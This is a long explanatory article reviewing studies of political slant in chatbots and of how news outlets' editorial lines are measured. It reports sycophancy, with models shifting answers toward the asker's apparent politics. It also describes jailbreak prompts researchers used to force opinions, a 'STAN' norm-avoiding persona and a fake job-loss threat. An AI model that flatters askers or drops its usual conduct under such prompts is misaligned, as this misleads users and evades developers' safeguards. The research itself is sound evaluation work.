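# Political slant in large language models, and whether a model can be tuned to a media outlet's stance

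## What political slant means for a model and for a news outlet

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all run on such models, and people ask them political questions, such as whether a tax is fair, who started a war or what a party stands for. The answers often have a slant, meaning that what they say, stress or leave out consistently favours one political side. Newspapers and broadcasters also have slants, which economists and political scientists were measuring long before chatbots existed. Both kinds of slant are relevant when someone trains a model on an outlet's articles or wants a chatbot that answers as the outlet would.

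A stance is the position a text or speaker takes for or against a particular issue, such as rent control, so it is narrower than a slant. An editorial line is what an outlet maintains over time: its set of stances and its habits in choosing what to include and how to word it.

### Where politics can enter a model

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a very large collection of text, much of it from the web, including whatever political opinions that text contains. This produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal but does not reliably answer questions. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) gives the example of a base model that follows a question about the capital of France with a similar question about Germany. The developer can then add continued pretraining, which is the same kind of training on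 a chosen body of text, such as one newspaper's archive. Anyone else can do the same if the model is open-weight, meaning that its parameters are free to download.

Instruction tuning turns the base model into an assistant by training it on questions paired with good answers. Timoneda cites work in which 13,000 pairs, or even 1,000, were enough. Preference tuning comes next. Usually, the model writes four to nine answers to a prompt, people rank them from best to worst, and training then favours the kind of answer that ranked high. For political topics, whoever writes the ranking rules must decide which questions have a right answer, which are matters of opinion and whose views deserve a hearing. Raters also tend to prefer agreeable answers, so the model becomes more likely to agree with whoever is asking, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

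Instruction tuning and preference tuning are both forms of fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Outsiders can also fine-tune open-weight models, often with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which needs less computing power because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

The training stages use very different amounts of data. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) lists the sizes for OLMo 3, a model with openly available training data. Pretraining used 4.05 terabytes of text, and a second, more carefully filtered round used 180 gigabytes. The instruction examples came to 3 gigabytes and the preference data to 810 megabytes, so the pretraining text was about a thousand times the size of those two combined.

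The size of a training stage does not reliably show how much it influences a model's politics. Ceron and colleagues found that the stances in the training text already show in most base models. But Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven base models with their finished chat versions on disputes between countries and found that the preferences mostly appeared after pretraining. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, for example, went from nearly neutral on China to odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Both results may well be right, since one study asked mainly about policies such as welfare and migration and the other about foreign conflicts.

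Slant can also enter after training. The developer places standing instructions, called the system prompt, before every conversation. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes one that asks for even-handedness, and reports that system prompts can substantially affect the answers. Filters may block a request or change a reply. Many chatbots also use retrieval, which means they fetch web pages when a user asks a question and answer from them, so their answers can reflect the pages' political slant.

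A model's answers can also depend on what it remembers about the user. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) had ChatGPT store a user's opinions on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, then asked it eight questions on other matters. Its answers contained more about "economy" and "local" for users with Republican opinions, and more about "democracy" and "global" for users with Democratic ones. This was a small qualitative study of one model, GPT-4o. Timoneda, using 7,500 scripted conversations across six systems, also found that several handled abortion differently depending on the politics the user had revealed.

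### Four meanings of "bias"

People who call a chatbot biased may have any of four things in mind, and a model can show one without the others.

The simplest form of political slant in a model is the position it states on an issue. Ceron and colleagues measure how consistently a model supports or opposes a policy across many wordings of the same statement, on a scale from −1 to 1, where a score near zero means that its answers are inconsistent. They call the result a stance rather than a bias because many readers assume that a bias needs correcting. OpenAI is stricter about its own products. Its *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) counts any political opinion that the model presents as its own as one form of bias.

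Even a model that declines to give opinions can lean politically in longer text, through its framing (wording, order and tone) and its selection of what to include. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a speech that was well received and contained controversial claims. Whichever of these two facts comes last in the sentence shapes the impression left by the whole sentence.

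Slant by selection depends on which facts are included, and every one of them can be true. In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) took left, centre and right articles on the same events, had a model answer a question from each article separately, and broke the answers into about 71,400 facts. About 47,000 appeared on more than one side, and about 19,200 appeared on only one side but looked neutral. About 5,200, or around 7 per cent, carried this kind of slant, meaning they were both one-sided and likely to sway a reader. That last figure is uncertain because an automatic pipeline applied the labels, and the human annotators it imitates agreed with each other only moderately.

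Source selection is a separate issue because it happens before the model starts writing. A chatbot that summarises faithfully will still give a lopsided answer if its search returned articles from only one side. OpenAI left web search out of its evaluation, saying that it involves separate systems. Lai and colleagues instead fixed the sources at one article from each of three sides. The models still used slanted facts from some sides more than from others.

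Unequal treatment can be detected only by sending a model matched requests from two sides. Anthropic does this with 1,350 pairs of prompts, and a model scores badly if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one position and a few bullet points for its opposite. In an example from Phan and colleagues, GPT-5.5 answered a request to attack Christianity with a long list of harms, but answered the same request about Islam with a refusal and a more guarded critique. *Poli-Bias* (2026) does the same for countries by swapping their names in otherwise identical prompts about a conflict. All seven models in that study treated countries in tension or active conflict less evenly than fictional or uncontested ones.

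Phan and colleagues define bias as this kind of inconsistency, so a strong opinion applied evenly does not count. OpenAI would score a model lower for the same opinion. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition, and the choice affects which model looks good. A model that hedges every political answer equally will pass a test of balanced tone, even though it is of little use to anybody. One that argues any side on request will produce slanted text each time, but everybody will find it useful.

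A model's measured slant also depends on who is asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), models leaned left under a standard prompt, but that lean collapsed, and in several cases reversed, when the asker was openly conservative. It hardly changed when the asker was openly progressive. A single score therefore describes how a model responds to a particular asker.

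### An outlet's editorial line and how to measure it

An outlet argues for its political stance openly in editorials. Its stance also shows in which events it covers, whom its reporters quote, which terms they use and what they put in the first paragraph. Nobody can measure all of that, and the common ratings reduce it to one position between left and right.

Some ratings rest on human judgement. AllSides (2026), a US organisation that rates news outlets, uses a panel of six reviewers, two each from the left, centre and right. Each reviewer judges 15 headlines and 7 full articles picked at random from an outlet's homepage, and articles count for more than headlines. On the AllSides scale, which runs from −6 to +6, scores within one point of zero are Center, and Left and Right begin at −3 and +3. AllSides first used this method on The Bulwark, which moved from Lean Right to Left with a score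 of −3.57. AllSides also runs blind surveys. In one from December 2024, 761 people rated articles from five outlets without knowing where they came from. Hiding the outlet's name removes readers' prejudice about the brand, but AllSides acknowledges that these surveys cover a small sample of an outlet's content and leave out the photographs.

The alternative is a classifier, a program that learns to sort texts. Boxell, Conway and Longuet-Marx (2026), in *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News*, collected about 182,000 links to news articles that US politicians had posted on Twitter, and trained a language model to predict from the text whether a Democrat or a Republican had posted each one. It was right 82 per cent of the time on articles held back from training. They then used it to score more than 9 million articles from 279 newspapers. When the test articles came from outlets absent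 from the training set, accuracy averaged 76.9 per cent, against 83.1 per cent for outlets that were in it. The gap could be due to chance, but it may also mean that the classifier partly recognises the outlet and not its politics.

An outlet's slant score is only an average of its articles. In *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on expert ratings of single articles and applied it to about a million pieces from roughly 100 US outlets. About 70 per cent of the variation in slant was within outlets. Opinion pieces and national news were much more slanted than local or international news. The New York Times, for example, publishes Bret Stephens, a columnist on the right, and for years also published Paul Krugman, a columnist on the left.

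An article's slant may come from the newspaper or from the writer. To separate the two, Boxell and colleagues studied journalists who changed newspapers. The slant of a journalist's articles should shift by the full gap between the two newspapers' averages if it depends only on the newspaper, and not at all if it depends only on the writer. The shift was 77 per cent of the gap and happened immediately, with no sign of gradual learning. A change of topics did not explain it, because the shift almost disappeared when the economists replaced each article's slant score with the average for its topic.

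The house line therefore dominates, but journalists keep some of their slant when they change outlets. By the same study's estimates, journalists account for 14 per cent of the differences in average slant between outlets and 10 per cent of the variation among articles. A newsroom population split evenly between Democrats, Republicans and non-partisans would move average slant by only 0.04 standard deviations. These estimates depend on strong assumptions about who moves where, and an earlier comparison across eight US online outlets found that writers adapted less. The slant that journalists carry with them may also reflect contacts or expertise rather than ideology, and the estimates count colleagues' influence on one another as part of the outlet's effect. A model trained on an outlet's archive is thus trained on a mix of the house line and the habits of many individual writers.

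### One event in three outlets

Suppose a government ends its subsidy on petrol and diesel. This saves 2 billion crowns a year and costs a typical household 30 crowns a month. About 20,000 people march in the capital. Lorry drivers block the ring road for six hours, and an ambulance gets stuck. The police arrest 140 people. Eleven people, including four officers, go to hospital. Three invented outlets report the day as follows.

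| Part of the text | Left-leaning paper | Right-leaning paper | Government-run broadcaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | Thousands march as fuel bills jump | Blockade traps ambulance on ring road | Fuel reform frees 2 billion for public services |
| Opening | A care worker who drives 40 km to her shifts | The six-hour closure | The minister's announcement |
| People quoted | A union leader, a charity, the minister near the end | A shopkeeper, a police officer, an economist on the national debt | The minister, a ministry official, a contented motorist |
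| Key words | "cut", "protesters" | "savings", "activists" | "reform", "isolated disruption" |
| Left out | The ambulance | The monthly cost to households | The march, the arrests and the injuries |

None of the three reports needs to contain a false sentence, and none of the reporters gives an opinion, so a test that checked only for stated positions would detect no slant. The two newspapers report the same core facts but differ in order, sources and vocabulary, and each omits one thing. The broadcaster leaves out most of the event.

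The broadcaster's stance also depends on who holds office, so a place on the left-right scale would describe it badly. If the next government brought the subsidy back, the two papers would probably keep their views, while the broadcaster would praise the new policy as it had praised the old one.

### Style, side and stance

Suppose someone trains a model on the left-leaning paper's archive and asks it for an editorial on the subsidy. The model may match the paper's style by opening with a person, writing sentences of similar length, and using the paper's preferred terms. An editorial in that style could still take any position on the subsidy.

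The model may also match the newspaper's political side, so that its answers fall on average where left-leaning outlets fall. A rating panel or a classifier like the one built on politicians' posts can test for this, but a classifier that partly recognises outlets may count a match in style as a match in politics.

Matching the paper's own stances is harder. Suppose this paper, despite its sympathy with the care worker, has argued for years that fuel subsidies should end for the sake of the climate and that poor households should get the money as cash. A model that had learned only to be left-leaning might well call for the subsidy to be restored. Regular readers would spot the mistake, but a left-right score would not reveal it. Readers also can't tell from The Bulwark's score of −3.57 where the outlet stands on taxes or abortion, and the three articles that AllSides picks out as examples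 all criticise Donald Trump or his policies. Testing for stance means comparing the model's position with the outlet's on each issue. The most informative issues are those on which the outlet disagrees with its own side, because a model that has learned only the side's views will get them wrong.

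## Questionnaires and voting records as tests of a model's politics

Most tests of a model's political positions use a questionnaire written for people. The most common is the Political Compass, a free online test that has hardly changed since 2001. It has 62 statements, such as "The rich are too highly taxed", each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. The website converts the answers into a position on two axes, one from economic left to economic right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to +10.

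### From an answer to a point on the map

To test a model, a researcher sends it one statement at a time, usually in a fresh conversation, with the permitted answers and an instruction to pick one. A program records each choice and enters it into the scoring form.

The website does not publish its formula. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, recovered it by submitting 372 sets of random answers and finding the weights that would produce the returned coordinates. Their version reproduces the site's scores with a typical error of about 0.003 points. Eighteen statements count only towards the economic axis and 43 only towards the social one. The remaining statement, about restricting monopolies, has no effect on the score.

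Switching from one extreme answer to the other moves the score by an average of 1.11 points on an economic statement and 0.47 on a social one. Suppose that the statement about taxing the rich has the average economic weight, split equally between left and right. Strongly disagreeing then moves a model's score 0.56 points to the left, and strongly agreeing moves it 0.56 points to the right. Milder answers move the score less. The economic coordinate is the sum over all 18 statements, so a model reaches −10 only if it gives the strong left-wing answer every time. Two models that take the same side on every statement can still get very different scores if one answers "strongly" more often.

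With so few economic statements, chance also affects the score. Random answers would average out at the centre of the map, but single attempts would scatter around it, with a standard deviation of about 2 points on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social one, based on Debevc and colleagues' figures.

### Most chat models land on the libertarian left

In early 2024, Rozado reported the results of giving 11 political tests to 24 chat models, ten times each (*The Political Preferences of LLMs*). On the Political Compass, the models averaged −3.7 on the economic axis and −4.2 on the social axis. Most of the other tests also put them left of centre. However, the Nolan Test rated most of the same models as centrist, and Rozado had no explanation for the difference.

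Rozado also tested five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. Their scores fell near the centre, about where random answers would, and Rozado treated the result as inconclusive. It might suggest that the lean enters after pretraining, but a model that cannot follow the question will also look neutral on any test of this kind. The base models gave unusable responses 42 per cent of the time, and the program that sorted the responses matched Rozado's own reading in only 56 per cent of a sample, against 93 per cent for chat models.

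Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested 26 models available in late 2025, again ten times each. Besides the Political Compass, they used two other free online tests, SapplyValues with 46 statements and 8Values with 70. On the Political Compass, 25 of the 26 models fell in the libertarian-left quarter of the map. The exception, Cohere's Command R, was only just on the authoritarian side.

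Scores within that quarter vary widely, though. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged −6.5 on economics, while Grok 4 averaged only −0.4. In another group of seven models, Grok 4.1 Fast scored +3.0, which puts it on the economic right.

### Where the inventories disagree

The three tests agree closely on economics, where their scores correlate at 0.91 to 0.92, but not on authority, as the scores of five models show. Negative numbers mean left or libertarian in the first three columns of scores, and positive numbers mean culturally progressive in the last.

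| Model | Political Compass, economic | Political Compass, social | SapplyValues, authority | SapplyValues, culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −6.5 | −7.8 | +1.3 | +7.4 |
| GPT-5 | −5.4 | −6.1 | +1.7 | +5.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.6 | −5.5 | +1.4 | +3.8 |
| Grok 4 | −0.4 | −5.8 | −4.4 | +5.9 |
| Command R | −1.4 | +0.6 | +0.1 | +2.7 |

GPT-5 scores as strongly libertarian on one test and mildly authoritarian on another. Across the models, the social score on the Political Compass barely correlated with the SapplyValues authority score (0.03) but correlated strongly with cultural progressivism (0.72). This is plausible given the statements in each test. The Political Compass asks about abortion, religion, cannabis and sex outside marriage. SapplyValues has a separate axis for culture, and its authority statements cover matters such as mandatory identity cards and whether society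 needs bureaucracy. A model that approves of both gay adoption and identity cards could therefore score as libertarian on the first test and authoritarian on the second.

Sakhawat and colleagues conclude that the social axis of the Political Compass mostly measures cultural values. Their figures could also mean that SapplyValues is the outlier, since the authority axis of 8Values correlates well with the Political Compass (0.74) but hardly at all with SapplyValues (−0.19). Either way, a "libertarian" score on the Political Compass is weak evidence that a model favours a less powerful state.

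In the same study, Sakhawat and colleagues checked whether test scores carry over to practical work. Each of the 26 models rated 1,063 news articles on a seven-step scale from far left to far right. The researchers compared these ratings with labels from Ground News, a news aggregator that combines the ratings of AllSides and two similar organisations. On average, the models placed articles about a quarter of a step further left than Ground News did. The models correctly identified 19 per cent of far-left articles and 2 per cent of far-right ones.

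That last contrast is weaker than it looks, because the far-left figure comes from 78 ratings of only three articles. The labels also describe whole outlets, even though Braghieri and colleagues found that most of the variation in slant is within outlets. The models' questionnaire scores did not predict their labelling errors, but a comparison of 26 models could easily miss a modest link.

### Votes on real motions

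A test based on voting records uses proposals that politicians have voted on, so nobody has to invent the statements, and it has many more of them than a questionnaire. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) collected 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian and 2,480 from the Spanish, along with the votes of 15, 9 and 10 parties respectively. They removed the preambles, which often argue for the motion, and asked each model to vote for or against what remained. In the Spanish test the models could also abstain.

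In all three countries, the models agreed most with parties on the left, such as the Dutch Socialist Party, and least with those on the far right, such as the Dutch PVV and Spain's Vox. Most models were also less likely to support the same motion when the prompt attributed it to a right-wing party. This happened with GPT-4o mini in all three countries.

Chen and colleagues then placed the models on a map that political scientists use for European parties, with scores from 0 to 10. On the Dutch votes, the models scored 4 to 6 on economics and 5 to 6 on culture, while progressive parties such as D66 and GroenLinks-PvdA scored 1 to 2 on culture. This puts the models near the middle of the map, even though the same votes make them look closest to the left. Inconsistent voting could explain this, since it would pull a model's estimated position towards the centre.

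Raw agreement can also mislead because a model that votes for almost everything will agree most with whichever parties support the most motions, even if it has no political preference. Chen and colleagues also used older or small models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

*Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) asked models to predict how members of the European Parliament had voted. The models were more accurate for left-wing and centrist groups. The test measures how well a model can imitate each side, not whether it takes that side.

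### Swiss referendums and Danish parties

Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, tested newer models and found that they leaned less to the left. Barmettler gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 Swiss national referendums and asked for a yes or a no on each. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused nearly every time, which left eight models. The same models had also answered Smartvote, a questionnaire that matches Swiss voters with candidates, and had generally agreed more with parties on the left than with those on the right. On the referendums, five of the eight agreed most with Die Mitte, a centrist party.

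Part of the change comes from the scoring. On Smartvote, "yes" counts as 100, "rather yes" as 75, "rather no" as 25 and "no" as 0. Barmettler squares the gap between the model's answer and a politician's, divides it by 100 squared and subtracts the result from 1. If a model answers "rather yes" to a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, it is 75 points away from a politician who says "no", so their agreement is 1 − 75²/100², or 44 per cent. Its agreement with a politician who says "yes" is 94 per cent. In a referendum, the same mild preference can only score 100 or 0. Agreement with the Social Democrats fell by 37 percentage points between the two tests. The change of scale explains some of that drop, but not why a different party came out on top.

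In the referendums, a habit of voting no could also be mistaken for a political preference. Grok 4.20 voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals and Mistral Large on 40, but both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. GPT-5.4 sided with the majority of voters on 47, which suggests that it had memorized some of the results.

A chatbot can recommend a different party from the one its own answers most resemble. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* describes tests from February and March 2026 on several models, including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. When the models took a test that Danish newspapers and broadcasters offer to candidates and voters, they all placed at or left of the centre, close to the Social Democrats and The Alternative.

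The researchers then created fictional voters from real candidates' answers and asked the chatbots which party each voter should choose. The chatbots disproportionately recommended the far-left Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance. Some chatbots never recommended the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats as a first choice. The results therefore do not show a simple lean to the left. Most of these models learned mainly from English-language text, so a lack of information about Danish parties may partly explain the pattern.

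### Forced answers

People who take the Political Compass test pick one of four answers to each statement, but many models often do not. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, gave ten models the statements and answers without requiring them to choose. Four of the models, including three versions of GPT, never picked an answer, and even the most compliant model did not pick one about a quarter of the time. In a sample of the responses that picked no answer, 95 per cent included a statement that the model could not express an opinion, and 63 per cent gave arguments for both sides.

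Ten of the 12 earlier studies that Röttger and colleagues reviewed had forced models to choose. If a model would normally decline to take sides, its forced choice is poor evidence of how it treats users. The prompts used to force a choice can also be strange. In one that Röttger and colleagues tried, the user would lose their job if the model didn't choose. *Beyond Partisan Leaning* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) dealt with refusals by telling the model to play a character called STAN, short for "Strive To Avoid Norms". Answers given in that role may reflect the character more than the model's usual behaviour.

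Debevc and colleagues found that models had different coordinates when they had to reason in free text before choosing an answer, so asking for an explanation first does not solve the problem.

### Wording, order and chance

Small changes in wording can greatly change a model's score. When Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 how it "perceives" each statement, it scored −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social axis. When they told it to state its opinion, it scored −3.2 and −4.4. That gap is larger than the one between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the website's 2020 map. Across ten wordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements.

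Rozado replied that the "spinning arrow" keeps pointing in a similar direction. In Röttger and colleagues' own wording test, both models stayed on the libertarian left throughout, which supports his point. Sakhawat and colleagues later tested the same ten wordings on seven models. On the Political Compass, differences between models accounted for roughly 95 per cent or more of the variation in scores, and wording for about 1 per cent or less.

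Those percentages depend on which models are compared. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored −6.3 on economics and Grok 4.1 Fast scored +3.0, a gap so wide that almost any effect of wording would look small. The researchers also changed only one line of an otherwise fixed prompt. Debevc and colleagues varied much more, including the language, instructions and answer format, and tested 300 combinations on each of eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models. These changes shifted the coordinates considerably, but most models still leaned libertarian left on average.

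The parliamentary results held up well when Chen and colleagues rephrased the voting instruction and replaced "for" and "against" with other pairs, such as "support" and "oppose". Small models changed some of their votes and the two GPT models rarely did, but the pattern of agreement with parties remained. Individual reversals can cancel out across thousands of motions. The check covered only the Dutch and Norwegian data, and a general tendency to vote yes could persist across the rewordings.

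The order of the answers also matters. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the options shifted the average answer of Phi-3-mini, a small model, by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the model favoured options later in the list. On a test that always lists "strongly agree" last, such a model would seem to agree more than it does. Larger models may be less affected.

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. In Sakhawat and colleagues' repeated runs, Claude Sonnet 4's position on the Political Compass hardly changed, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's typically varied by about a point. Yet eight of the 12 studies in Röttger and colleagues' review did not report the settings that control this randomness, and in six of those eight, each question was probably asked only once.

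Debevc and colleagues avoid random draws by reading the probability the model gives each answer and taking a weighted average. But *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) notes that scores based on probabilities still usually change with temperature, the setting that makes output more or less random.

### Loaded statements and American categories

Better prompts cannot fix a poor questionnaire. *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) objects that the makers of the Political Compass have documented little about how they wrote and tested its statements. Some statements seem irrelevant, such as the one on astrology, and others steer the answer. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that people who refuse available work should not expect society's support, which counts as right-wing, but it also agreed with a statement from the World Values Survey,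 a long-running academic survey, that government should do more to provide for everyone.

Faulborn and colleagues put statements from both sources to 11 models, let the models answer freely in most versions of the prompt, and trained a classifier to sort the answers. Their score compares agreement with right-wing and left-wing statements:

Score = ½ × [(share agreed − share disagreed, right-wing statements) − (share agreed − share disagreed, left-wing statements)]

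The score runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). Suppose a model agrees with 70 per cent of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20 per cent, for a net agreement of 0.5. It agrees with 30 per cent of right-wing statements and disagrees with 60 per cent, for a net agreement of −0.3. Its score is half the difference, (−0.3 − 0.5) / 2 = −0.4. A model that agrees with everything scores zero, so a habit of agreeing no longer counts as a political position.

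No model in this study was clearly on the right, and most of those trained to follow instructions leaned left. GPT-4 was close to the centre. The Political Compass exaggerated the lean of some models, especially GPT-3.5, and the two questionnaires' rankings of the models agreed only moderately. Base models again averaged near zero, but the wording of the prompt could move them from one side to the other. The base version of Llama 2 7B scored moderately left when the prompt asked for its opinion and strongly right when the prompt said "please respond". The results are also incomplete because the researchers discarded about a third of all answers, which the classifier could not label with enough confidence.

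Even a well-designed survey reflects the country it was written for. Peng and colleagues asked 43 models from the United States, China, Europe and the Middle East American survey questions, such as whether the US military should stop people from crossing the border illegally. The prompts set every conversation in the United States to give the models the same frame of reference, and most leaned left or centre-left. This allows a fair comparison on American disputes but doesn't show where a Chinese model would stand on Chinese ones.

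The centre of the Political Compass is not universal either. Debevc and colleagues see no reason to think that a score of zero on both axes matches the average citizen of any particular country today. A model may also answer differently when the questions are translated. In Barmettler's referendum test, GPT-5.4 was 98 per cent consistent across the four Swiss national languages, while Mistral Large was only 50 per cent consistent.

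### What a score can and cannot establish

A questionnaire can show which way a model leans when it has to choose, and it can be used to compare models tested under the same conditions. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass on roughly these grounds, as a consistent basis for large comparisons. The scores also respond to training. Rozado moved GPT-3.5 left and right on these tests by fine-tuning it on partisan text.

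*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that a left-wing lean must exist because so many studies report one, even though many of their methods are poor. The number of studies is weak support if they share the same flaws. Stronger evidence comes from Faulborn and colleagues, who found a lean with free-text answers, and Chen and colleagues, who found one with parliamentary votes. Together, these results make a moderate left-wing lean likely in many chat models, though its size is uncertain.

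A score near zero is harder to interpret. The model may hold moderate views, hold strong left-wing and right-wing views that cancel out, or answer without regard to the content. Debevc and colleagues rotate the order and labels of the answers so that a preference for the first option averages out to zero. This removes a false political lean, but it also makes a small model that always picks the first option look centrist.

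A score also does not reliably predict what a model will do elsewhere. In Barmettler's study, a model's position on Smartvote did not predict its direction in the referendums, though eight models are too few to rule out a link. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) adds that forced-choice surveys do not resemble how people use chatbots, so essays and ordinary conversations need separate tests.

Barmettler's method could also be used to test a model tuned to a newspaper, which requires comparing the two issue by issue. A researcher could work out the newspaper's position on each Smartvote question from its editorials, then apply the agreement formula to each pair of answers.

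## Tests on open-ended answers and real conversations

A questionnaire cannot show how a chatbot responds when people ask it to explain a tariff, summarise a candidate's record or draft a letter to an editor. *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, a critique of an early questionnaire study, argues that political bias matters mainly if chatbots nudge people during open-ended conversation.

Written answers also contain information that a questionnaire doesn't capture. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) point out in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* that a text in favour of stricter criminal sentences can stress the victims or public order, and that a model may refuse to write a persuasive post on an issue but agree to write a policy memo on it.

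### Who scores the answers

Scoring a written answer requires reading and interpreting it. In one study, researchers at Stanford and Dartmouth had more than 10,000 Americans judge the slant of models' answers. Human judging is slow and expensive, so most large tests now use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers according to written instructions.

LLM judges tend to agree with each other more than people do. When Anthropic had models decide whether pairs of answers were even-handed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed 92 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for human raters in a similar exercise. However, two judges may agree because they share the same bias.

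Judges can also apply the same instructions differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them, though polite and neutral, had not done what the user asked. GPT-5 and the other judge disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4.

### The Washington Post's test

In June 2026, The Washington Post asked six models political questions and sorted the answers by whether they contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments or both. The questions came from researchers, according to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*.

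The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers and only right-leaning ones in a single answer. DeepSeek's V4 Pro came next, with only left-leaning arguments in 70 per cent. GPT-5.5's answers supported higher taxes on the wealthy and a single-payer health system, in which the government insures everyone. Both models' answers opposed the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades.

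Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93 per cent of its answers and only the left-leaning side in the other 7 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only the left-leaning side in 43 per cent of its answers, and Grok 4.3 did so in 40 per cent. Even Arya, a model that the right-wing social network Gab advertises as conservative and Christian, gave only left-leaning arguments half the time.

The Post labelled only 180 answers, or 30 per model, so a single answer moves a model's result by more than three percentage points.

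Critics object mainly to the instructions given with the questions. The Post told the models to answer in no more than 30 words, in language suitable for a ninth-grade pupil (aged about 14). Thirty words leave little room for a second argument. One critic reran the test on two of the models, got similar results with the Post's instructions, and then removed the restrictions in steps. The table shows the share of answers that gave only left-leaning arguments.

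| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43% |
| Rerun without the 30-word limit | 62% | 17% |
| Rerun without any of the instructions | 34% | 9% |
| Same, without fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

The fringe questions are those on which fewer than 30 per cent of Democrats took the left-leaning side or fewer than 30 per cent of Republicans took the right-leaning one. One asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory. Only Gemini offered an argument in favour, saying that expansion could strengthen the economy. The Post counts that kind of answer as balanced, but declining to argue for conquest is weak evidence of a left-wing slant, though deciding which questions to drop is also a judgement.

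The short answers do not explain all of the slant, because a text can present both sides and still favour one. The critic had two newer models check the answers behind the last row of the table for such a preference. About 73 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers and 30 per cent of Claude's leaned at least slightly to the left, though few leaned strongly. The Post's figure of 80 per cent therefore probably overstates how often ordinary users get one-sided text from GPT-5.5, but the model still leans left without the word limit.

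### The Swedish election study

Before Sweden's parliamentary election in September 2026, Bruinsma and colleagues asked six models to write texts on political proposals. They took the writing tasks from IssueBench, a test that Röttger and colleagues published in 2026. It contains 3,916 templates, such as "Write a short speech on X", based on requests that real users had sent to chatbots.

Bruinsma and colleagues chose 77 templates, translated them into Swedish and combined each one with 107 proposals, such as adopting the euro or lowering the age of criminal responsibility. Ninety-seven of the proposals came from online voter guides, which also list the positions of the eight parties in parliament. Each prompt had three versions, one neutral, one that called the proposal a good idea and one that called it a bad idea. They sent 148,302 requests, and all but about 2,000 produced usable text.

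Gemini 2.5 Flash acted as the judge. It labelled each text as wholly for the proposal, mostly for, balanced, mostly against or wholly against, or as a refusal. The researchers converted the five positions into scores from +2 to −2 and averaged them over the texts from neutral prompts. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, for example, Grok 4.3 wrote 11 texts wholly in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 balanced, 17 mostly against and 20 wholly against. It refused three times. Its position was therefore

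(2 × 11 + 1 − 17 − 2 × 20) / 74 = −0.46.

When the researchers published the study, they had not yet finished checking the judge's labels against human ones.

The models differed most in how readily they took a side. On 77 of the 107 proposals, most of GPT's texts were balanced. On 50 proposals, most of Grok's texts were wholly supportive, and the same was true of DeepSeek's texts on 38. All six models generally argued for or against a proposal when the prompt told them to.

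The researchers then measured the average distance between each model's positions and each party's. The centre-left Social Democrats were closest to all six models, at distances between 1.45 and 1.52 out of a maximum of 4. Other parties were nearly as close, and no model was significantly closer to one party than to another after a correction for the number of comparisons. Chalmers University of Technology's press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), names Grok as the exception.

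This middle position may partly come from the method, because the prompts called neutral can still steer a model towards support. The paper's own example of a neutral prompt asks for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any of the 107 proposals, and the five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender but also +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act. As on a questionnaire, a model that tends to agree with whatever is proposed can appear moderate.

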